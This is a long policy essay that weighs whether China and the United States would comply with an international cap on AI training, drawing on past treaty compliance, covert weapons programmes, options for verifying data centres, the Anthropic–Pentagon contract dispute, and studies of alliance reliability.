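CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to stop producing it by 2010. An international fund had agreed to pay China about $150 million to close its CFC production, and China reported that it had stopped production.

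Atmospheric scientists kept measuring CFC-11. Its concentration should have fallen steadily, because the only expected emissions were leaks from old foam and refrigerators. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that the fall had slowed and that someone was probably making the gas again. Worldwide emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012.

Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used weather models to trace where the air had come from. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, they report that annual emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly from Shandong and Hebei.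 Science News puts this at 40 to 60% of the global rise. Few stations were near enough to other possible sources to show where the rest came from. The factories had probably made much more CFC-11 than the stations detected, since foam traps most of the gas and releases it over decades.

Meanwhile, foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, usually because it was cheaper than the legal substitute. Chinese officials at first disputed that illegal use was widespread, but they also inspected foam makers across the country and closed some illegal production sites. Emissions then fell quickly, and by 2019 measurements at the same two stations showed that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

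Most of the evidence points to weak control of companies rather than a decision in Beijing. The government gained almost nothing from cheaper foam and risked embarrassment over a treaty it was proud of. The offenders were scattered, mostly small, and breaking Chinese law. Some local officials may have known and ignored the violations, as they have with other national rules. The speed of the cleanup suggests that Beijing could have acted sooner if it had looked harder.

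A rival worried about AI would take limited comfort from this, because a secret training run is dangerous whether a ministry ordered it or failed to notice it. The foam makers went undetected, or at least unstopped, for about five years, while a training run can be over in months. A data center also does not release a gas that a foreign station can sample. It is encouraging, though, that the problem shrank dramatically within about a year after foreigners published evidence that China could not easily dismiss.

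### Which promises China keeps

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that China has a consistent history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens. Phase One and the payment-card case support this claim. But "consistent" is too strong, because the WTO rulings on grain and rare earths did change Chinese policy, at least for some years.

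Ann Kent found that China had a mixed record in *Beyond Compliance* (2007), which covers arms control, finance, the environment and human rights. She distinguishes the early steps of compliance, joining a treaty and filing reports, from the later steps of changing domestic law and practice. China usually did better on the early steps, where it did well, than on the later ones, though it improved over time. Its record was particularly weak on torture, where full compliance would have limited the Party's own police.

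The table compares the cases on four features that might explain compliance. The ratings are rough, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| Promise | Clear terms | Outside measurement | Low cost | Domestic beneficiaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports | Not at first | No | No | No | Broken, later partly kept |
| Nuclear exports | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly kept since 1997 |
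| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes | Large tests only | No | Few | Large tests stopped; small ones disputed |
| Civil nuclear inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| WTO rulings | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly kept, often narrowly |
| CFC-11 ban | Yes | Yes, but slow | Yes | Some | Companies broke it, then Beijing enforced it |
| Commercial hacking | No | Partly | No | Few | Kept briefly at best |
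| South China Sea ruling | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rejected |
| Hong Kong | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Broken in 2020, according to Britain |
| Phase One purchases | Yes | Yes | No | Few | 57% of target |

How much China had to give up best explains which promises it kept. It mostly kept the four that required little sacrifice, if the CFC-11 ban counts as kept after 2019. Of the six that required a large sacrifice, only the test moratorium has a comparable record. Clear terms and outside measurement were not enough on their own, since China failed to comply with the South China Sea ruling and missed the purchase targets, which had both. Domestic beneficiaries seem to help, but their effect is hard to separate from the size of the sacrifice, because China gives up less by keeping a promise that pleases a powerful industry.

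A cap on AI training would be expensive, and China's AI companies would lose from it. Some Party leaders might welcome a limit on technology that could escape their control, but their support would be less reliable than that of a nuclear industry waiting for American reactors. The cap could at least have clear terms, because negotiators can set a numerical limit on computing power, whereas a ban on certain kinds of research would invite arguments like the one over the M-11's range. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that an outsider can check. It cautions that some methods for checking are more mature than others.

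The test moratorium is therefore the most useful precedent. It limited China's military power relative to a stronger rival, and China stopped the explosions that foreigners could detect. A training cap might work about as well if inspectors could reliably find large chip clusters. Otherwise, the missile promises of the 1990s would be a closer precedent. Promises to report accidents or announce large training runs would require China to give up much less, and it might keep them for the same reasons it admits nuclear inspectors.

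Ten cases are too few to test four features, especially when the rater already knows the results. The sample is also skewed. Governments tend to sign what they already expect to do, so their record overstates their willingness to make sacrifices. China has refused to join the treaty banning landmines and has stayed out of nuclear arms reductions, so nobody can tell whether it would have complied. Journalists and officials skew the sample the other way by writing about breaches and ignoring hundreds of routine agreements on matters like air traffic and mail.

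An average compliance rate can be misleading. In a made-up example, nine in ten of a country's promises are easy to keep, and it keeps 90% of those but only 30% of the hard ones. Its overall record is 84%, which clears the 0.75 compliance threshold in the earlier example, even though it would probably break a hard promise. An American negotiator should give most weight to the few cases in which China gave up something it badly wanted, though the evidence on those cases is the thinnest.

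## Secret state programmes under past treaties and under limits on AI firms

A government could hold every AI company to a cap and still let its army or intelligence agencies train larger models. This would be legal if the agreement limited only companies and cheating if it limited everyone, but the danger to the rival would be the same. A covert state programme is government work that is hidden from the other parties and either breaks a commitment or falls outside its terms. Several governments have run such programmes under weapons treaties, some for a decade or more.

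### What AI laws leave out

Existing AI laws mostly exempt the state's most sensitive work. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The EU kept this exemption when it amended the Act in 2026. The Act also exempts research and testing on systems that have not reached the market, so both exemptions would cover a model that a defense ministry trained and kept for itself.

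The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defense at all, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Human rights treaties still apply to such work. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption. Governments also have some freedom to decide what the clause covers, because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out about the EU law.

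Members of the US Congress have proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone released an advanced model. But an intelligence agency has no reason to release its models, so a rule about releases would do little to restrain it unless Congress explicitly covered internal use. The White House's 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI already exempt national security systems.

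China's rules are broadly similar. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such services. The Data Security Law lets the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, write its own rules for military data.

These exemptions are unsurprising, because none of the laws was meant to restrain an arms race. Similar exemptions would do more harm in a commitment to limit AI, because some of the most dangerous uses of AI are military. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, gives the examples of finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, recruiting spies with highly persuasive AI and disrupting an enemy's AI systems. He thinks neither country is likely to give these up.

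### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and, at about the same time, started the largest biological weapons programme in history. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to 1969–1971 and finds that the programme violated international law for more than 20 years.

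Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program, posed as a commercial organization. Ken Alibek, its deputy head before he moved to the United States, describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. His book *Biohazard* lists the ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences among the participants. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the whole program employed more than 40,000 people, 9,000 of them scientists.

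Scientists did much to persuade the Soviet leadership to back biological weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West. He supposedly remarked that the Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas considers Ovchinnikov's influence vital, though the military's General Staff had the final say. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the main history of the program does not establish, in 900 pages, why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them on.

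Distrust of the United States was probably part of the reason the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the weapons being destroyed. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was still running. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known this was false, but did not necessarily pass this on. Many of the people whose restraint the United States wanted in return never learned that it had kept its word.

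The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted this, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, but the convention provided for no inspectors.

Proof came ten years later, in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed a program that FAS describes as ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. His account led George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and John Major to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, according to The Guardian (2001). Soviet officials decided to continue the cover-up anyway, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Boris Yeltsin admitted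 the violation in 1992, but Russian officials denied it again under Vladimir Putin. Russia's military biology institutes are still closed to outsiders.

### Krasnoyarsk and Iraq

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide missile defenses. In 1983 an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the government dismantled the radar. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site mainly because building in the far north would have cost more.

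Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared, and they found nothing missing. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. When the Gulf War started in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors found more than twenty with the help of a defector and satellite images.

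The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors look beyond declared material. The United States accepted the rules but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance, and China accepted a narrower version than most countries did. Both are recognized nuclear powers, so inspectors would not have visited their nuclear weapons plants in any case. But their choices suggest how each would approach inspections of military AI.

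### The American germ projects

On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had been running secret projects close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The factory had produced only harmless bacteria. Military intelligence officials also planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax like one Russian scientists had described.

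The government defended the projects as research on protection, which the convention permits. That defense is stronger for the anthrax than for the bomb, because the convention allows small amounts of germs for protective purposes but makes no such exception for devices that deliver them. Lawyers in the Clinton administration had disagreed about the bomb. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual declarations under the convention, and six weeks before the article appeared it had rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced inspections.

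These projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and nobody has shown that the United States meant to use what it made. Russian or Chinese officials could not have known that from outside. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it let governments train dangerous models to test their own defenses, since a model built to find weaknesses in American networks could find them in Chinese ones too.

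### What gave them away

| Program | Treaty | Hidden for about | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Biological Weapons Convention | 17 years | A defector |
| Iraq's bomb program | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspectors |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty | 4 years | A satellite |
| US germ projects | Biological Weapons Convention (disputed) | 4 years | Journalists |

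The dates are rough because governments rarely disclose when they began violating a treaty. The sample also leaves out any programmes that are still secret, so it overrepresents those that failed to stay hidden.

Satellites found the radar quickly because it was huge and its position alone broke the treaty. They could also photograph Soviet biology institutes, but a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from above, so outsiders needed information from someone who had worked inside. Although tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet program, it took 17 years for one of them to defect and describe it.

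Discovering a secret AI training program after seventeen years, or even four, would be far too late, because the rival that discovered it might already have lost the race. Slow detection therefore makes restraint riskier and raises the compliance threshold.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Large AI data centers, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, are visible to satellites. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images and public records, partly from their cooling equipment. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a private group can make such estimates for both countries, US and Chinese intelligence agencies can presumably make better ones.

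But a satellite image cannot show what the chips inside a data centre are doing. The same building could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and the customer could be a bank or an army. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides the possible checks by how much cooperation they need. Some require little or no access to the suspected country, some require its permission, and others depend on rules about the chips themselves. Outsiders without permission can find large facilities, but they usually need access or special hardware to learn what a facility is for.

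Governments are reluctant to give foreigners that access. Lawfare describes techniques for reducing the risk, in which one country would run an agreed test on its secret data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it had run the right test on the right data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a similar scheme that would put monitoring devices in data centers and analyze the records in a separate data center checked by both sides.

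This could work well for the chips a government admits to having. The Oxford report also notes that it is harder to verify that something is absent than that it is present. A rival worried about a secret program would want to verify absence. The report predicts that detailed rules for AI inside weapons would face severe political obstacles.

The joint paper by Shih and colleagues is useful mainly as a sign that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a research agenda. They treat verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure as three complementary approaches. They think finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as cooperation from public authorities. For a military site, those authorities would have to include the military.

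*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that, with enough preparation, checking AI agreements need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors solved. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close the gaps quickly if political will appears. The Institute for Progress similarly wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

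Inspecting civilian sites first would be easier. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests the IAEA's inspections of China's civil nuclear industry as a model for AI, even though the Chinese regulators involved are not independent of the Party. These inspections are a good model for inspecting companies, but a military could train AI systems at uninspected sites, just as China can make bomb material at sites the IAEA does not inspect.

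### Governments as customers

As far as outsiders know, neither government builds its own frontier models. Both rely on companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but it soon fell out with Anthropic over limits the company set.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On March 3 he formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products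 within 180 days. According to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down during important military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

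On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

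A Chinese official could fairly conclude from the case that promises by American AI companies will not restrain the American military, but the case is weaker evidence about a treaty. Hegseth asked for any *lawful* use, and a treaty backed by an act of Congress would change what was lawful. The dispute was also about how the Pentagon could use a finished model, not how large a model anyone could train. And it was public, with reporters covering the company's refusal within days and judges ruling on the dispute within months.

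China's long-standing official policy of military–civil fusion aims to turn civilian technology to military use. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies and citizens to support intelligence work. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found many private companies and universities among the suppliers, as well as the old state-owned arms makers.

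Both militaries therefore depend on civilian developers, and both governments expect those developers to cooperate, but a rival can see more of this relationship in the United States. It is hard to imagine a leading Chinese AI company suing the defense ministry, whatever the Party's real authority over such firms. The contract notices show that China is not completely opaque, but Washington would probably learn about a similar dispute there later than Beijing learned about the American one, if at all.

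### Scarce chips and people

Some people reply that a state program would need the same scarce chips and engineers as the companies, so limiting the companies would hold back the state too. Scher and colleagues rely on part of this argument when they call verification practical. Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones.

The argument's strength depends on the size of the training run. By the arithmetic in MIRI's draft, 1,000 H100s, worth roughly $31 million in 2025, would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Either defense ministry could afford many such clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips more than three years. A modest military cluster could therefore easily break a strict cap, but its runs would be far smaller than the largest commercial ones. If algorithms kept getting three times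 more efficient each year, though, after three years the cluster could do what would have taken one 27 times larger at the start.

A halt could also make chips and engineers less scarce. Companies that had to stop training would have idle chips and thousands of engineers with less to do, and a government that had exempted itself from the halt would be the obvious one to buy the chips and hire the engineers. The argument from scarcity is much stronger while companies are still competing for the same chips.

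Biopreparat shows that a closed state can keep a very large workforce quiet. American AI researchers would probably be harder to silence. They change employers often, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 staff of frontier AI companies signed a public letter asking the government to prepare for international coordination on slowing automated AI research. But if AI systems take over much of AI research, a secret program would need fewer people, so fewer could expose it.

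Chips are a better constraint than people as long as governments count all of them. If inspectors tracked each chip from the factory, they could compare the number made with the number in declared sites, and a large shortfall would be a warning even if no inspector could enter a military base. The count would miss chips sold before tracking began. An agreement that exempted the armed forces from the count would give up the best evidence either side was likely to get.

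## Statistical studies of whether democracies keep promises better

The United States and China have rarely promised to limit something they badly wanted, so political scientists have looked for evidence by comparing many countries over a century or more. Most of their data concern military alliances and threats of force, because governments write alliances down and historians know which wars followed. Scholars still disagree about whether democracies are more reliable, and the best evidence that they are comes from promises quite unlike a limit on AI.

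### How often allies keep their promises

In the 1980s researchers checked whether states joined their allies' wars and found that they did so only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this was the wrong test. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some do not require anyone to fight, so an ally that stayed out of a war often had not broken a promise. They compared what states did with what their treaties required and found that the two matched 74.5% of the time.

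Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression and so did not require it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

Later estimates are lower. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the same approach to 2003, and in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) collected updated data and tried several coding rules.

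| Study | Period | Share of tested alliances kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| – defense pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | About two thirds |

In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has fulfilled no alliance commitments since 1945. Storm thinks the method partly explains this result. Researchers count an alliance only when a war tests it, so an alliance that deters every attack never enters the sample. They also count a commitment as fulfilled only if the ally joins the fighting. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships but stayed out of the battle. A yes-or-no measure of whether the United States went to war does not count that help.

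### Are democracies better allies?

Kurt Taylor Gaubatz studied how long alliances lasted between 1816 and 1965 in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996). Alliances between two democracies lasted longer than others, but alliances between a democracy and an autocracy did not. A US-Chinese agreement would also pair a democracy with an autocracy. Duration is also a rough measure of reliability. Many of the democratic alliances began after 1945, when their members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, and were still running when the data ended.

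Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, looked instead at what states did once a war had started. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their promises. Great powers were more likely to do so than weaker states, because they face smaller consequences. States were also more likely to break their promises if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The United States is both a democracy and a great power, so these results do not clearly predict what it would do.

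Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argue that a treaty commits future voters who had no part in making it and may not want to fight another country's war. In their data, democracies were less likely than autocracies to fight alongside an ally. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how studies code the data, since a state that stays out of a war is not always breaking a promise.

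*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) offers another explanation for the apparent democratic advantage. Democracies cluster in places such as Western Europe, where neighbors fought for centuries and then settled their disputes, so wars seldom test their alliances. Suppose every country breaks 30% of the alliances that a war tests. If wars test 10% of democracies' alliances and 40% of autocracies', democracies will break 3% of all their alliances and autocracies 12%, even though both are equally reliable when tested.

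In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman address this with a split-population model, which allows for a group of cases that never face a serious risk. Once they also model how states develop, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other countries. This is a strong objection to studies of how long alliances last, but a weaker one to Leeds's 2003 study, which counted only alliances that a war had tested.

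Gibler and Nieman also find that alliances formed during conflict are particularly unreliable. This is a slight reason to doubt that an AI accident would produce a lasting agreement, although an accident is not a war and might leave both governments wanting the same thing.

### When a new government inherits a promise

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) comes closest to addressing what happens to commitments when a new administration takes office. The study tests whether leaders break the promises they inherit when they depend on different supporters than their predecessors did.

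The researchers identified changes in the source of a leader's support, rather than counting every new leader, because a successor can have much the same backing, as George H. W. Bush did when he followed Ronald Reagan. The Quality of Government Institute's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, which describes a later version of the data, defines such a change as one where the groups that keep a leader in power differ from those that kept the predecessor there. Trump's succession to Obama would count as a change under this definition.

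In the study's data on bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001, these changes made autocracies more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date. Iran's revolutionary government, for instance, canceled the shah's 1959 defense agreement with the United States in November 1979. In democracies, changes in support had no effect on the chance of an early ending.

This should give a Chinese negotiator some, but limited, reason to trust an American promise after an election. The study's failure to find an effect in democracies doesn't show that none exists, especially if early endings are rare. The study also leaves out alliances with three or more members, such as NATO, and it concerns endings before a scheduled date, whereas MIRI's draft has no end date.

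*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the test to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade, using data from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as autocracies, and often more so, on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. Both tended to change trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives two reasons for the general pattern. The first is that democratic leaders need large coalitions, so a new leader's supporters are likely to include many of the old leader's. If each leader needed half the population and supporters were drawn at random, half of the new leader's supporters would also have backed the old one. In an oligarchy where each leader needed only 5% of the population, 5% would have. But most American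 voters support the same party at every election, so the overlap between a Democratic president's voters and a Republican's is much smaller than half.

The second reason is that legislatures, courts and officials can stop a new leader from abandoning a commitment. Mattes points out that in Trump's first term, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia and voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO, which the United States never left. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court. American judges have dismissed similar challenges to presidents who left treaties, so this protection is weak in the United States, where it would matter most for an AI treaty.

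The exception for trade may matter more for AI limits than the general result does. Mattes notes that trade is highly salient and creates clear winners and losers at home. A cap on AI training would do the same, whereas a UN vote costs companies almost nothing. If the pattern for trade also held for the cap, the American advantage in keeping inherited promises could disappear.

The data are also little help in judging recent American withdrawals, because they end in 2018, before Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties. Even with later years added, none of the four measures would directly record an exit from an arms control treaty or the Paris Agreement. In *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, a Rice University article on the book, Leeds suggested that Brexit and some of Trump's changes might be exceptions. Mattes was less sure that the pattern would last.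 She worried that polarization could leave few voters in the middle to pull leaders toward moderate policies, and that some leaders might undo their predecessors' work for its own sake.

### Threats and the leaders who make them

Statistical studies of audience costs usually measure how often the target of a threat resists. If democratic threats are more credible, their targets should back down more often.

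In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks tested whether democracies make more believable threats, using military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She separated autocracies whose elites could punish the leader from those whose elites could not. Democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies, including one-party states. Threats from personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates the party and the army, were less believable. A one-party state should therefore not lose credibility merely because it holds no competitive elections.

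In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that many of the disputes in the usual datasets contained no threat. The datasets could also record a state as not resisting when nobody had asked it to do anything. For example, a government that does nothing after a foreign patrol boat seizes one of its fishing vessels has not necessarily given in to a demand. They instead used a dataset of more than 200 explicit demands backed by the threat of force, and found that threats from democracies were no more successful than threats from other states.

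This is a serious problem for the claim that democracies are more credible. It also weakens Weeks's comparison, which used one of the datasets they criticized. But a threat's success is an imperfect measure of its credibility. A target may believe a threat and still refuse because the demand is too costly. Governments also choose when to make threats, so a democracy that threatened only its most stubborn opponents would have a poor success rate even if everyone believed it.

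### Where Xi's China fits

If the type of autocracy matters, so does whether China is still a one-party state in the sense these studies use. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared autocracies using computer-coded news reports from 1990 to 2004. They expected one-party states to cooperate more than personalist ones because one-party leaders are more accountable, their policies are harder to change and outsiders can follow their politics more easily. The evidence largely supported this expectation. However, the news reports of cooperation include visits and aid as well as agreements, and a friendly visit is weak evidence of whether a government will keep a difficult promise for decades.

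Most datasets from that period class China as a one-party state. The widely used classification by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz stops in 2010, two years before Xi became Party leader. Older results for one-party states therefore describe China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao better than China under Xi.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, and Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the Party and the Central Military Commission, had no formal term limits. The change mattered mainly as a sign that he did not plan to leave on his predecessors' schedule. He took a third term as Party leader in October 2022 with no obvious successor. Susan Shirk, a specialist on Chinese politics, had already described his leadership in 2018 as a return to personalistic rule.

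Weeks's later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), distinguishes "machine" regimes, where civilian elites can restrain the leader, from "boss" regimes, where the leader dominates them. China was a machine under Hu and has moved well toward a boss regime under Xi. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a Politburo member and vice chairman of the Central Military Commission whom Xi had promoted.

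China is still more than a personal dictatorship. Party congresses meet every five years, and a large organization trains and promotes officials and carries out policy. This probably helps China carry out an agreement more than it restrains Xi from abandoning one. Someone using these studies should treat China's commitments as less credible than those of a typical one-party state, but more credible than those of a regime that consists of little besides the ruler's family and guards.

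The research on inherited promises is also hard to apply to China because a handover from one Communist Party leader to another may not count as a change in the source of support, even though Chinese policy changed enormously between Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Xi is 73, so a twenty-year halt would almost certainly outlast his rule, and the data are of little use in predicting what his successor would do with it.

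### Who signs in the first place

All these comparisons face a selection problem, because governments choose which promises to make. The best-known dispute about this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Members can decide when to accept this obligation. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted it were much less likely to impose restrictions. She also found that democracies complied less often than autocracies, while countries with a strong rule of law complied more.

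Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that countries that accepted Article VIII were different to begin with. The Fund generally encouraged them to accept only when they seemed able to comply. Suppose 50 countries plan to keep payments free and 45 of them sign, while another 50 plan to impose restrictions and only 5 of them sign. If every country does what it planned, 90% of signers and 10% of non-signers will keep payments free, and the treaty will seem extremely effective without having changed any country's behavior.

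When von Stein modeled the decision to sign together with the decision to comply, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by comparing signers with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. Their method can correct for differences that researchers have measured, but not for a government's private intentions. Von Stein's method is meant to account for those too, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the unmeasured differences work.

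Democracies may be especially selective about what they promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, found that democracies are more likely than other states to form alliances that promise only consultation. When they promise to defend an ally, they are more likely to limit the circumstances in which the promise applies. Democracies could therefore have a good record partly because they make promises that are easier to keep, and an AI cap would be hard to keep.

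Signing a treaty may change a government's plans or only reveal that it already intended to comply. Either way, a rival has more reason to expect compliance after the government signs, and that may be enough for the rival to trust it at first. But a treaty that only identifies willing governments offers no protection once a government becomes unwilling, and a halt lasting decades would have to continue even then.

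Treaties might also change behavior by helping domestic groups that want their government to comply. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, discusses this idea and points to Stephen Chaudoin's work on the people who stand to lose from compliance, who can also organize. For AI, these opponents would include rich companies, while the benefits of avoiding an accident would be spread across the whole population.

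### From alliances to a limit on AI

Allies usually want each other to survive, whereas the United States and China would be making promises to a rival. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a change in a rival's leadership may bring friendlier policies, but only a change in its governing institutions can be expected to end the rivalry. Neither country is likely to change its political system for an AI agreement, but they could sign one without ending their rivalry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed on arms limits.

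Secrecy is a bigger difference. The alliance studies measure open failures to help, so they don't show how often democracies or autocracies cheat in secret. A country that rarely breaks promises openly could still cheat when it expects not to be caught.

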